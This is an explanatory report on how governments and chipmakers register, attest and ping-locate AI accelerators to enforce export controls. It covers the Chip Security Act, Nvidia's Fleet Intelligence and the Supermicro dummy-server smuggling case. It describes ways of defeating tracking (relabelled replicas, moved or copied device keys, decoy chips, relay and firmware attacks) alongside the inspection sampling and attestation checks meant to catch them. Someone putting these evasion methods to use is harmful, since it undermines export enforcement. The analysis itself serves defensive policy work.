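# Chip substitution, decoy fleets and identity transplant in the tracking of AI accelerators

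## How AI chips are registered, identified and located

Tracking AI accelerators means keeping a reliable record of where advanced AI chips are, and who holds them, after their makers sell them. An accelerator is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. Governments want this record mainly to enforce export controls. Chip substitution is a family of tricks that can make the record wrong even when every distance measurement is correct. An operator leaves something in the expected place (a dummy, a relabelled part, a component that carries another chip's identity, or a real chip kept for show) while the computing happens somewhere else. Each trick targets a particular part of the tracking system.

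### Export controls and the route from designer to user

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. The restrictions aim to keep adversaries from developing and deploying advanced AI, according to *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. Some controlled chips can still be exported. In early December 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the United States still allowed Nvidia's H200 chips into China case by case, but not the newer Blackwell generation.

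*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate is uncertain because prosecutors and journalists have exposed only a little over ten schemes. Those schemes establish a minimum, and researchers have to model the smuggling that nobody has detected. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the three researchers behind the CSET study, told Tavenner that it makes a big difference whether the undetected share is 50% or 90%.

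The existence of AI chip smuggling is no longer in dispute. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) recounts that on 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips.

The way AI chips are made and sold helps smugglers. US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but the chips are made in factories outside the country, where US law enforcement cannot easily reach. The designer often does not sell directly to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller first, and it can be diverted at each sale. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described the usual pattern in Transformer's 2025 article *Chip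 location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports the GPUs into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

### One server, eight identities

For example, a cloud company might buy a server with eight GPUs, a common building block of AI data centres, for a site in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Each GPU is built around a die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The manufacturer seals the die into a package, often together with its memory, and some recent packages hold two dies. Each package sits on its own circuit board, and the eight boards plug into a larger one that links them. The server's metal chassis holds this assembly along with ordinary processors, network cards, fans and power supplies. A customs officer sees the chassis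 and its label, but the export controls exist because of the eight packages inside.

Tracking this server requires a record of it, a way to check that a given device is the one in the record, and a way to locate that device.

The record is a chip registry. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes an entry that might hold a unique identifier such as a serial number, the company that bought the chip, and the country or site of deployment. The registry's level of detail matters. If the Johor server has a single entry under its chassis number, someone can remove four GPUs and the entry will still be accurate. Eight entries, one per GPU, close that gap but require more bookkeeping whenever a technician replaces a faulty part. The registry also goes out of date as soon as a buyer fails to report a sale. For this reason, CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing each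 chip's intended location even as the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

The crudest identity check is to read the serial number, either from the label or through software, but anyone who has read it can repeat it. Attestation is a stronger check, in which the GPU signs a statement about its identity and state, such as which firmware it is running. Each GPU signs with its own device key, a secret number that no other device should have. The manufacturer vouches for a matching public number, which anyone can use to check the signature but not to produce one. The root of trust is the hardware component whose key and start-up code everything else relies on. If that component is fake or somebody has moved it, every statement that relies on it is worthless, even if the cryptography is sound.

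In the running example, each of the eight GPUs has its own root of trust and device key, so the server can return eight separately signed answers. Much of this may need no new chip hardware. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows that the necessary key is already embedded in its processors.

IAPS compares the scheme to the way mobile networks block stolen phones. Each phone has a unique number, and the network refuses to connect it if that number is on a register of stolen handsets. The scheme's lookup is similar, but its proof of identity is a signature made with a secret key, which is much better evidence than a number alone. A valid signature still shows only that something holding the key produced the answer, and gives no direct information about the rest of the server.

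### One ping, step by step

The last part is location, which can be checked by sending someone to Johor to look or by having a computer measure how long the chip takes to reply. The second method, ping-based location verification (IAPS calls it delay-based), needs landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. Suppose one is in Singapore, just across the strait from Johor. A check on one GPU then runs as follows.

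1. The landmark server generates a fresh random number, sends it to the GPU and starts a clock.
2. The number travels through the network to the server in Johor, which hands it to the GPU.
3. The GPU signs the number with its device key and sends the signature back.
4. The landmark server stops the clock when the reply arrives. It then checks the signature against the public number on file for that GPU. Because the random number was new, nobody can have recorded a suitable reply in advance.
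5. The verifier turns the elapsed time into a maximum distance and compares this with the location in the registry.

The conversion in the fifth step rests on physics. Light in glass fibre moves at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 km per millisecond. In a round trip of *t* milliseconds the signal has to go out and come back, so it can have spent at most half the time travelling in one direction. The distance *d* therefore obeys

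*d* ≤ 200 × *t*/2 = 100*t* kilometres.

A reply after 2 milliseconds puts the GPU within 200 km of Singapore, which is consistent with Johor. Hainan, an island in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take close to 20 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight fibre cable. The 2-millisecond reply therefore rules out Hainan without anyone having to trust the cloud company.

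The bound gives only a maximum distance to the chip. Cable detours, router delays and the time the GPU needs to sign all increase *t*, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the circle's radius. A slow reply is therefore weak evidence of location, because the chip may be far away or may be nearby on a congested line. A holder can always make a chip seem more distant, but a smuggler needs to make it seem closer, which is hard.

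A verifier might assume the slower speeds typical of the public internet to get a tighter estimate, but IAPS points out that an adversary with dark fibre (private cable free of ordinary traffic) could then respond faster than expected and appear nearer than it is. Dark fibre gives no advantage against the plain 100*t* rule, which already assumes a direct, empty cable. A radio link could beat that rule because signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier worried about radio would have to use 150*t* instead.

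With several landmarks, the verifier can draw several circles, and the chip must lie where they overlap. Export control often requires only confirming that a chip is not in a restricted country, for which one well-placed landmark may be enough. IAPS considers this check close to ready for use, but the general problem of finding a chip anywhere on Earth still open.

The main practical requirement is landmarks close to the large data centres. IAPS estimates that a software-only scheme would probably cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. However, Transformer also cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Using existing cloud machines would reduce this cost, and one demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used them. Either way, the cost is small compared with the value of the chips.

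A ping works only if the chip's holder lets the message through. IAPS stresses that the method lets owners make verifiable claims about where their chips are, and does not let anyone monitor owners against their will. A smuggler can avoid being located by keeping the chip offline. The registry helps in this case, because a registered GPU that has stopped replying gives investigators a lead.

### The four criteria

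CSET compared five groups of methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning and network mapping as well as pings. It assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. Every other method failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

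More accurate ways of locating a chip tend to be less secure, as figures from IAPS illustrate. Satellite positioning can be accurate to within about 3 metres in good conditions, but equipment costing around $200 can fake the signal, and the signal may not reach inside a data centre. Methods that infer location from nearby networks can be accurate to within 50 to 500 metres in favourable conditions, but they depend on infrastructure that an adversary can manipulate. Pings are accurate to within 10 to 1,000 km. A coarse location that is hard to fake is more useful for checking whether a GPU has left Malaysia for China than a precise one that is easy to fake.

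CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). By the formula above, 20 miles corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time. This is easily accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Johor or Hainan, but not whether it is in a particular Johor data centre or a warehouse across town.

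CSET would therefore use both methods, with pings as the routine check, because its cost simulation favoured them, and inspectors to follow up leads. It wants a certified third party to run the landmark servers so that no company assesses its own compliance. CSET thinks location verification has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention, and values it chiefly for generating leads and raising smugglers' costs.

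### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties followed with their own version on 15 May (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The original gave industry 180 days. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 sets a later deadline and a looser requirement. According to the passages quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary must, within one year of enactment, require every covered chip sent to or moved within a foreign country to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable".

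The definition of that mechanism covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and periodic on-site audits qualify. Pings are only one of the options from which the Commerce Department can choose. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, fairly objects to the word "periodic" because an operator who can predict a visit can clear the site beforehand. According to Faisal, the department could also settle for inventory monitoring, a category that CSET found insecure. Whether the Act produces a system that meets CSET's criteria will therefore depend largely on the regulations.

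In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In an interview published by MIT Technology Review on 12 November and summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia had told him privately that it could carry out the bill's measures. He recalled Nvidia's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions but never putting it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account. The account is one legislator's recollection, and he supports the bill, but it is consistent with what Nvidia's products already do.

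The Act would become law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December, the day of Huang's hearing. The House text came out on 8 December at more than 4,000 pages. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) confirms that the Chip Security Act is one of the bill's three export-control measures. On 9 December Congress had not yet passed the bill, though The Business Times expected it to do so within days. Negotiators may have altered the March wording, but if they kept the one-year limit, the tracking requirement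 need not take effect before the end of 2027.

### Fleet Intelligence

Meanwhile, Nvidia acted on its own initiative in December 2025 by announcing Fleet Intelligence, free and optional monitoring software for data-centre GPUs. The software shows operators where their GPUs are and how healthy they are, and checks the GPUs' integrity cryptographically. It judges location from server data and communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It therefore combines an identity check with a location check, much as in the Johor example.

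Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool stopped being purely voluntary on 30 November 2026. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will require it of "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. It will also keep sending people to customer sites to verify that products are still there.

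Nvidia says the tool monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, about a quarter of the number smugglers are thought to have taken into China in two years. Nvidia both sells the chips and runs the service, which CSET's advice on independent operators was meant to avoid.

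## Why a true location reading can still mislead

Suppose the landmark server in Singapore pings one of the eight GPUs in Johor, and a correctly signed reply comes back after 2 milliseconds. An export-control official would like to conclude that the cloud company is doing its AI computing in Johor, as the registry says, and not in China. That conclusion rests on four premises, where L is the registered place:

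1. Location: a valid reply came from near L.
2. Identity: the registered device sent that reply.
3. Capability: that device is a full working accelerator.
4. Use: registered devices do the operator's relevant computing.

Relevant computing is the work that export controls are meant to limit, mainly training and running advanced AI models. The use premise matters when an official wants to know where the company's computing takes place, but not when the official only wants to know whether one particular GPU has left Malaysia.

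### What the timing supports

The 2-millisecond delay shows that something able to sign with the GPU's device key was within 200 km of Singapore, but not what it was. IAPS divides most delay-based schemes into geopositioning, which turns delays into distances, and cryptographic proof of identity. The signature is that proof, but if the key has ever left the GPU, the signature doesn't support the claim that the GPU itself replied. Neither component tests whether the GPU can still do arithmetic or what anyone uses it for.

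Better timing strengthens only the evidence of location. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a 5G radio and a cryptographic engine into the GPU's package, so that replies bypass the operator's software. In the paper's simulations, the verifier rejected every reply that an attacker relayed over fibre from 300 km away. With ordinary 5G, it caught every reply only when the relay was at least 2,000 km long. But the proposal assumes that the package is tamper-resistant, and therefore that nobody has separated the key from the chip.

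A small calculation shows how little a better location measurement can add. The chance that all four premises hold is a product,

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄,

where each factor is the probability of one premise, given that the premises before it are true. Take invented values of 0.99 for location and 0.9 for each of the others. *P* is then about 0.72. A perfect location measurement would raise it only to 0.73, whereas raising the identity factor to 0.99 would bring it to 0.79.

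### Where each substitution fits

Most forms of substitution leave the location premise true and make one of the others false.

| Substitution | What is in Johor | Where the computing happens | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity transplant | Other hardware, carrying the part that holds the GPU's key | Wherever the GPU has gone | Identity |
| Cloned identity | Other hardware, holding a copy of the key | Wherever the GPU has gone | Identity |
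| Dummy | A non-working replica | Wherever the GPU has gone | Capability |
| Stripped device | The registered device without some of its computing parts | Wherever those parts have gone | Capability |
| Decoy | The genuine GPU, kept for show | On other chips | Use |
| Unregistered chips | The genuine GPU, perhaps doing honest work | Partly on chips missing from the registry | Use |

A decoy in the table's sense is a genuine, registered chip in the right place, and every statement it signs is true. The operator relies on observers to assume that it does the work. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, use the word for an impostor that an adversary leaves behind to answer the pings after moving the real chip. That impostor signs with another chip's key, so it belongs under cloned identity.

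In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also warned that anyone who extracts a chip's private key can make other chips impersonate it. They judged that existing chips were probably insecure against the most capable states. The remedy is to bind the key to the whole working device, so that nobody can separate the two without being detected.

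A dummy has no key and cannot answer a ping, but it can deceive people who count boxes and read labels. Strictly, it also breaks the identity premise, since it is not the device in the record. The table lists it under capability because testing whether it works will expose it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, advise inspectors to physically probe equipment and check that it works. A remote verifier would need a timed computation that only a full accelerator can finish fast enough.

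Relabelling does its damage earlier, when somebody creates the registry entry that all four premises take as given. If a smuggler passes off a controlled GPU as a weaker, uncontrolled model, no landmark server will ever ping it. If a weak card is registered as an H100, every later reading of its location may be accurate but useless. Avellar and Grunewald also warn of serial-number swapping, in which someone moves the identifier from one chip to another. If this is done after registration, to fool an inspector, it breaks the identity premise instead.

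Three other attacks can defeat tracking without substituting anything. In a relay attack, the real GPU responds from too far away, but over a link fast enough to keep the extra delay within the verifier's tolerance. In a firmware attack, the attacker changes the code on a genuine device so that it misreports its state or stops reporting. An attacker can also corrupt the timing servers and falsify the travel times directly.

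### Four hard cases

Suppose a fault disables half the cores of one GPU in Johor. The GPU is still in the right place and still signs with its own key. The capability premise fails if "full" means the rated performance of the model in the registry, because the company now has less computing power than its entries show. But this is not substitution, because the disabled cores do no work anywhere and no computing has moved to China. Correcting the entry makes the premise true again. However, a stripped device could give the same poor result in a performance test, so someone may have to open the server to find out whether parts are broken or missing.

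Next, a technician repairs the board by fitting a new GPU. Nobody has cheated, but the identity premise fails until somebody updates the registry. If the registry records each GPU's public number, the new GPU's signature will not match and the verifier will notice at once. If it records only the board's serial number, the entry will look correct while describing a GPU that is no longer there.

Such repairs are common in large fleets. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, which found that operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the 100,000 GPUs that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitors would need about 450 replacements a year, or more than one a day. Whoever runs a registry therefore has to treat mismatches as routine and account for each GPU that is removed. Otherwise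 an operator could report a working GPU as broken and sell it.

The third case is a registered cluster with a remote foreign user. All eight GPUs work, and the cloud company rents them to an AI developer in Shanghai who logs in over the internet. The registered devices are in Johor and do all the computing there, so this is not substitution either. All four premises hold, but they only establish where the computing happens and do not cover who receives the results.

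Until recently this kind of rental was often legal. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI firms legally rent Nvidia chips overseas. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting round the export restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered companies.

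The Shanghai rental may therefore now break the rules, but the pings from Singapore will look the same as before. Evidence of a violation has to come from customer records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing capacity a cloud provider supplies to each customer.

In the last case, the Johor site complies in every respect, but its owner also runs an undeclared data centre. The registry's entries for the eight GPUs are all true, yet the use premise fails. Whether the GPUs are decoys depends on why the owner keeps them. If the owner keeps them to earn money from ordinary customers, they are not decoys, but the official's conclusion is just as wrong.

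A second site is hard to discover from the first. Scher and Thiergart thought hiding AI chips among other computers or building secret data centres would probably be too easy, although a search might find sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. They would rather track chips from the factory onward, so that few can go missing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to collect evidence of how declared clusters use their computing power, but excludes undeclared computing from its scope.

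Nuclear inspections provide a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency at first relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities. Avellar and Grunewald note that this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's clandestine nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to use a broad range of information about a state's nuclear capabilities. For AI chips, this would mean combining pings with purchase records, intelligence and other evidence about the operator as a whole. Any search for decoys also has to start with that combined evidence.

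### The case that location says too little

Some critics think the rented cluster shows that location is the wrong thing to track. Hoefer (2025), a government-relations strategist, argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that a chip's location is informative only in context. A GPU in Singapore, he writes, might serve a US company's regional cloud customers or belong to a training cluster that a China-linked intermediary controls. He wants Congress to focus on who acquires chips and how they use them. He expects the cost of tracking to fall mainly on responsible US companies, while smugglers carry on much as before.

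Supporters of tracking advertise the limits of a location reading. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that a ping would reveal nothing about what a customer is doing with the chip. Burga meant this as reassurance about privacy, but the same limit prevents an investigator from learning who benefits from the chip.

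Location data is still useful. The March text of the Chip Security Act, as Rehman quotes it, calls for verifying whether a chip has gone to "destinations of concern". If a controlled GPU turns up in Shenzhen without a licence, something has gone wrong regardless of whose model it is training. Hoefer's preferred tools also have gaps. For example, vetting a buyer before a sale cannot show whether the GPU leaves the buyer's site a year later.

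The checks on use are also weaker at present. Avellar and Grunewald separately rate methods for verifying end-location, end-user and end-use. They give ping-based location checks a high rating for effectiveness, computing-capacity audits a medium one, and comparisons of a customer's declared use with its line of business a low one. These are the judgements of two researchers, one of whom works at IAPS, where the ping proposal originated. Still, they suggest that replacing location checks with use checks would address a broader question but answer it less well.

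*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, questions whether technical controls inside chips can substitute for institutional enforcement. Most supporters of these controls do not claim that they can. AI Frontiers says that BIS is badly underfunded and, without more staff, may struggle to act on what the checks find.

Supporters mainly reply that a chip that shows up outside its intended location gives BIS a lead, and that smugglers have to spend resources to avoid this. CSET's Feldgoise, who explained this to Tavenner, said the added burden could deter some smuggling, but that it is impossible to know exactly how much. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. This is good evidence for choosing pings over inspections as the routine check,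 but weaker evidence that either is worth the money, because that depends partly on deterrence, which nobody can measure.

How expensive a check needs to make evasion depends on who is cheating. Avellar and Grunewald consider a check useful if it raises the cost of evasion at all, even if evasion remains possible. Scher and Thiergart, who are considering states that might spend billions of dollars to break a treaty, want verification to make a violation several orders of magnitude more expensive. The lower standard seems reasonable for export controls, since much of the smuggling is done for profit and higher costs can make it unprofitable.

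The reply is weakest against substitution. A smuggler who leaves a convincing substitute in Johor produces no lead, because the registered device still seems to be in place. The location check is then useful only to the extent that substitution is difficult. A replica and a sticker may be enough if an inspector only reads labels, but if a landmark server requires a signature from a key inside the die, the smuggler may need highly specialised tools to get at the key.

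## Dummy servers, moved labels and how inspections can catch them

The most detailed public account of dummy servers comes from a New York criminal case concerning Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds AI servers around Nvidia's GPUs. Prosecutors allege that three men linked to the company diverted its servers to China, put thousands of replicas in their place in Southeast Asia, and used the replicas to mislead first Supermicro's auditors and then the US government.

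### The Supermicro case

The US Department of Justice announced the charges in March 2026 in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro, sat on its board and was a senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The release refers to the company only as a US manufacturer. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, confirmed the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the three were associated with it.

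According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which it calls "Company-1", to order servers as if for the company's own use. The servers, many of them assembled in the United States, went to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes, and they went on to China. Nobody involved had a licence to export them there.

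Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That figure covers all of its purchases, though headlines report it as the amount smuggled. The Justice Department gives a figure for the diverted servers only for about three weeks from late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China.

Supermicro's compliance staff responded to the growing orders by putting shipments on hold and starting audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, managed the auditors' access, and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

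Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of dummies where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. That number is plausible, because $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 servers at an assumed price of $300,000 each. The Justice Department published photographs of dummies in a warehouse rented by Company-1, taken in connection with a Supermicro audit in August 2025. According to KION, a California broadcaster, the indictment also alleges that Sun supplied photos and videos of staged servers to a compliance auditor who was "off-site enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense.

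In December 2025 the Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where they should be. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the dummies from August, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and put the dummies back into Supermicro's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them. The indictment, as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), also accuses Sun of making false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald add that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say in its release whether it succeeded.

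Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. He will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang is still a fugitive. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after Supermicro received a grand jury subpoena (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). An investigation led by Supermicro's board found no evidence that the company's current senior managers knew of the scheme, though the company released few details.

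On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that adds a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case. They accuse him of conspiring with Liaw and Chang to divert servers to China, partly on behalf of a company called Megaspeed and its customers (US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026)). According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), Supermicro put Megaspeed on a compliance hold in about February 2025, and Liaw allegedly then tried to order more than 1,000 servers for it through a Japanese company. Shao, like Chang, is at large. Megaspeed has described its business as "legitimate and lawful".

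No court has yet tested the prosecutors' allegations against Liaw, Chang or Shao, but the evidence that the dummy servers existed is strong. It includes photographs, camera footage and a guilty plea from one of the men accused of preparing them.

### What the inspectors checked

According to the public account, the Commerce officer's in-person inspection mainly established that objects shaped like Supermicro servers, with suitable labels, were in a warehouse. The officer allegedly faced a false escort and machines that Sun had relabelled and repacked. The auditor did not establish even that the objects were in a warehouse, because the pictures Sun sent could have come from anywhere.

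The warehouse was important to the deception because Company-1 could claim that the machines were in storage, which would explain why none of them was running. A ping-based check works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, so it can't locate a server in a box. Inspectors therefore had to visit the warehouse and test the machines.

Several extra steps were available, and they differ a good deal in what they would have caught.

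| Extra step | Effect on the replicas | What might still get past |
|---|---|---|
| Powering up a machine | Exposes a non-working replica at once | A cheap working computer in the same case |
| Signed attestation from the GPUs | Exposes anything without the registered keys | Other hardware carrying a moved or copied key |
| Examining the labels | May reveal that someone has removed and reattached them | A replica with a well-made label |
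| Checking the escorts' credentials | Exposes the false law-firm assistant, but not the replicas | Genuine employees who are in on the scheme |
| Short notice | Leaves less time for relabelling | Replicas that are already in place |

Powering up one machine would probably have been enough to expose the replicas, because they did not work. It would be a poor rule for future inspections, though, because a smuggler who expects it can put an ordinary motherboard in the case so that the fans spin and a screen lights up. Attestation is much harder to fake. The inspector picks a server, has it connected to power, and challenges each of its GPUs from their own laptop, as a landmark server would do from a distance. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers as a quick screen and using attestation of a powered-on chip for confirmation. A server of this kind can draw around 10 kilowatts at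 full load, and some warehouses could not power many at once, but the inspector can test them one at a time.

Short notice would have been of limited help, because some of the dummies used in August were used again in December, and an unannounced visit in between might have found them ready. Only the relabelling seems to have needed time. A surprise visit is more useful against an operator who has to bring in equipment for the day.

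Checking credentials takes almost no effort. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company submit the names of its representatives beforehand, so that inspectors can compare them with the people who turn up. An impostor does not prove that the servers are dummies, but would give inspectors a good reason to open them.

### How many machines to check

An inspector cannot power up thousands of servers, and does not need to. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the machines are missing, with substitutes in their places, and that testing a substitute always exposes it. A single random check then fails to find one with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* independent checks all fail is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the probability of finding at least one substitute is

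*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 10% of the machines are missing, 29 checks give a 95% chance of detection. If only 1% are missing, the same chance takes about 299 checks. The number of checks needed for 95% detection is roughly 3 divided by the fraction of machines missing.

The formula does not include the size of the fleet, so about 299 checks are enough for either 5,000 or 100,000 machines if 1% are missing. It slightly overestimates the checks needed at a small site because it assumes that the same machine may be tested twice. If 10 out of 100 machines are missing, an inspector who never repeats a check needs 25 checks, not 29.

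However, 1% of a fleet of 100,000 GPUs is still 1,000 GPUs. If a smuggler takes only 100 from that fleet, *f* is 0.1% and the inspector needs about 3,000 checks. Random sampling therefore works well against wholesale diversion but poorly when a smuggler takes a few GPUs at a time.

The checks also have to be independent, and checks on GPUs in the same server may not be. If a smuggler removes whole servers, the eight GPUs in a server are either all present or all missing, so an inspector who tests all 32 GPUs in four servers has made only four independent checks. With 10% of the servers missing, the chance of detection is 34%, compared with 97% for 32 independent checks.

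Sample size was not the difficulty in the Supermicro case. If nine in ten of the servers in the warehouse were replicas, powering up two at random would have exposed the scheme with 99% probability. The trouble was that reading a label could not tell a replica from a server. This can be added to the formula. Let *s* be the probability that a check recognises a substitute when it meets one. Then

*P* = 1 − (1 − *fs*)ⁿ.

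When *s* is 0.5 and 10% of the machines are missing, the inspector needs 59 checks instead of 29. If the test is to read a serial number and the smuggler has put the right sticker on the dummy, *s* is zero, so *P* is zero even if the inspector reads every label in the building.

Both formulas assume that the operator being inspected can neither choose the sample nor prepare it. If the inspector accepts photographs from the operator, the operator has chosen the sample and the formulas no longer apply. An operator with a few genuine servers could also prepare the sample if it learned in advance which serial numbers the inspector wanted, by moving those labels onto the genuine machines. The inspector should therefore name the machines on the spot and go straight to them. Attestation also helps, because a relabelled server still signs with its own keys.

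The inspector also needs a list to sample from, which the operator should not write. Avellar and Grunewald report that BIS already holds quantities and end users from licence applications and export filings. But these records show total shipments over time, not what should be at a site today. Ordinary exporters do not have to keep inventory logs for BIS, whereas data centres in its "validated end user" programme must keep them and report twice a year. Even without a list, an inspector may notice that a building is far too small for the chips it supposedly holds. The false leases would have made such doubts easier to dismiss.

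### Random return requests

A government can have a few chips sent to it instead of sending an inspector to them. Avellar and Grunewald describe a scheme in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a registry and tell the owners to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Owners might have 24 to 48 hours. Staff would check each chip's identifiers and send it back. A late or missing chip, or one that showed signs of tampering, would lead to further investigation or an on-site audit.

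BIS can spread its requests over time. If 10% of an owner's chips are gone and BIS makes three requests a month, the chance that at least one request falls on a missing chip within a year is nearly 98%. The chance of detection may be lower, because the owner could still produce the chip or something that looks like it.

The two-day deadline is meant to stop an owner from fetching the real chip from abroad. It leaves time for the flight, since Hong Kong to Singapore takes about four hours, but for every request the smuggler would also have to find the chip, remove it from a working cluster in China and bring it through customs. Avellar and Grunewald would require the owner to use an established courier such as DHL or FedEx, to make it harder to ship the chip from somewhere it should not be. A shorter deadline would also help, but it would cause more false alarms from honest owners who are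 slow to ship.

The easier way to evade the request is to send a substitute, either a replica with the correct identifiers or a real chip with a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald want embassy staff to be trained to recognise both. Training alone seems a weak defence, because someone reading a number off a GPU can be deceived in much the same way as an inspector reading one off a box. A better test would be to install the returned GPU in a compatible server and obtain a signature from it. The office would then need the right server for each model, which favours a few well-equipped centres over a desk in every consulate. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with a small number of high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

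Returning a chip disrupts the owner less than one might expect, because data centres already have procedures for replacing failed GPUs and BIS could lend a spare from a reserve stock while the original is away.

### Video inspections

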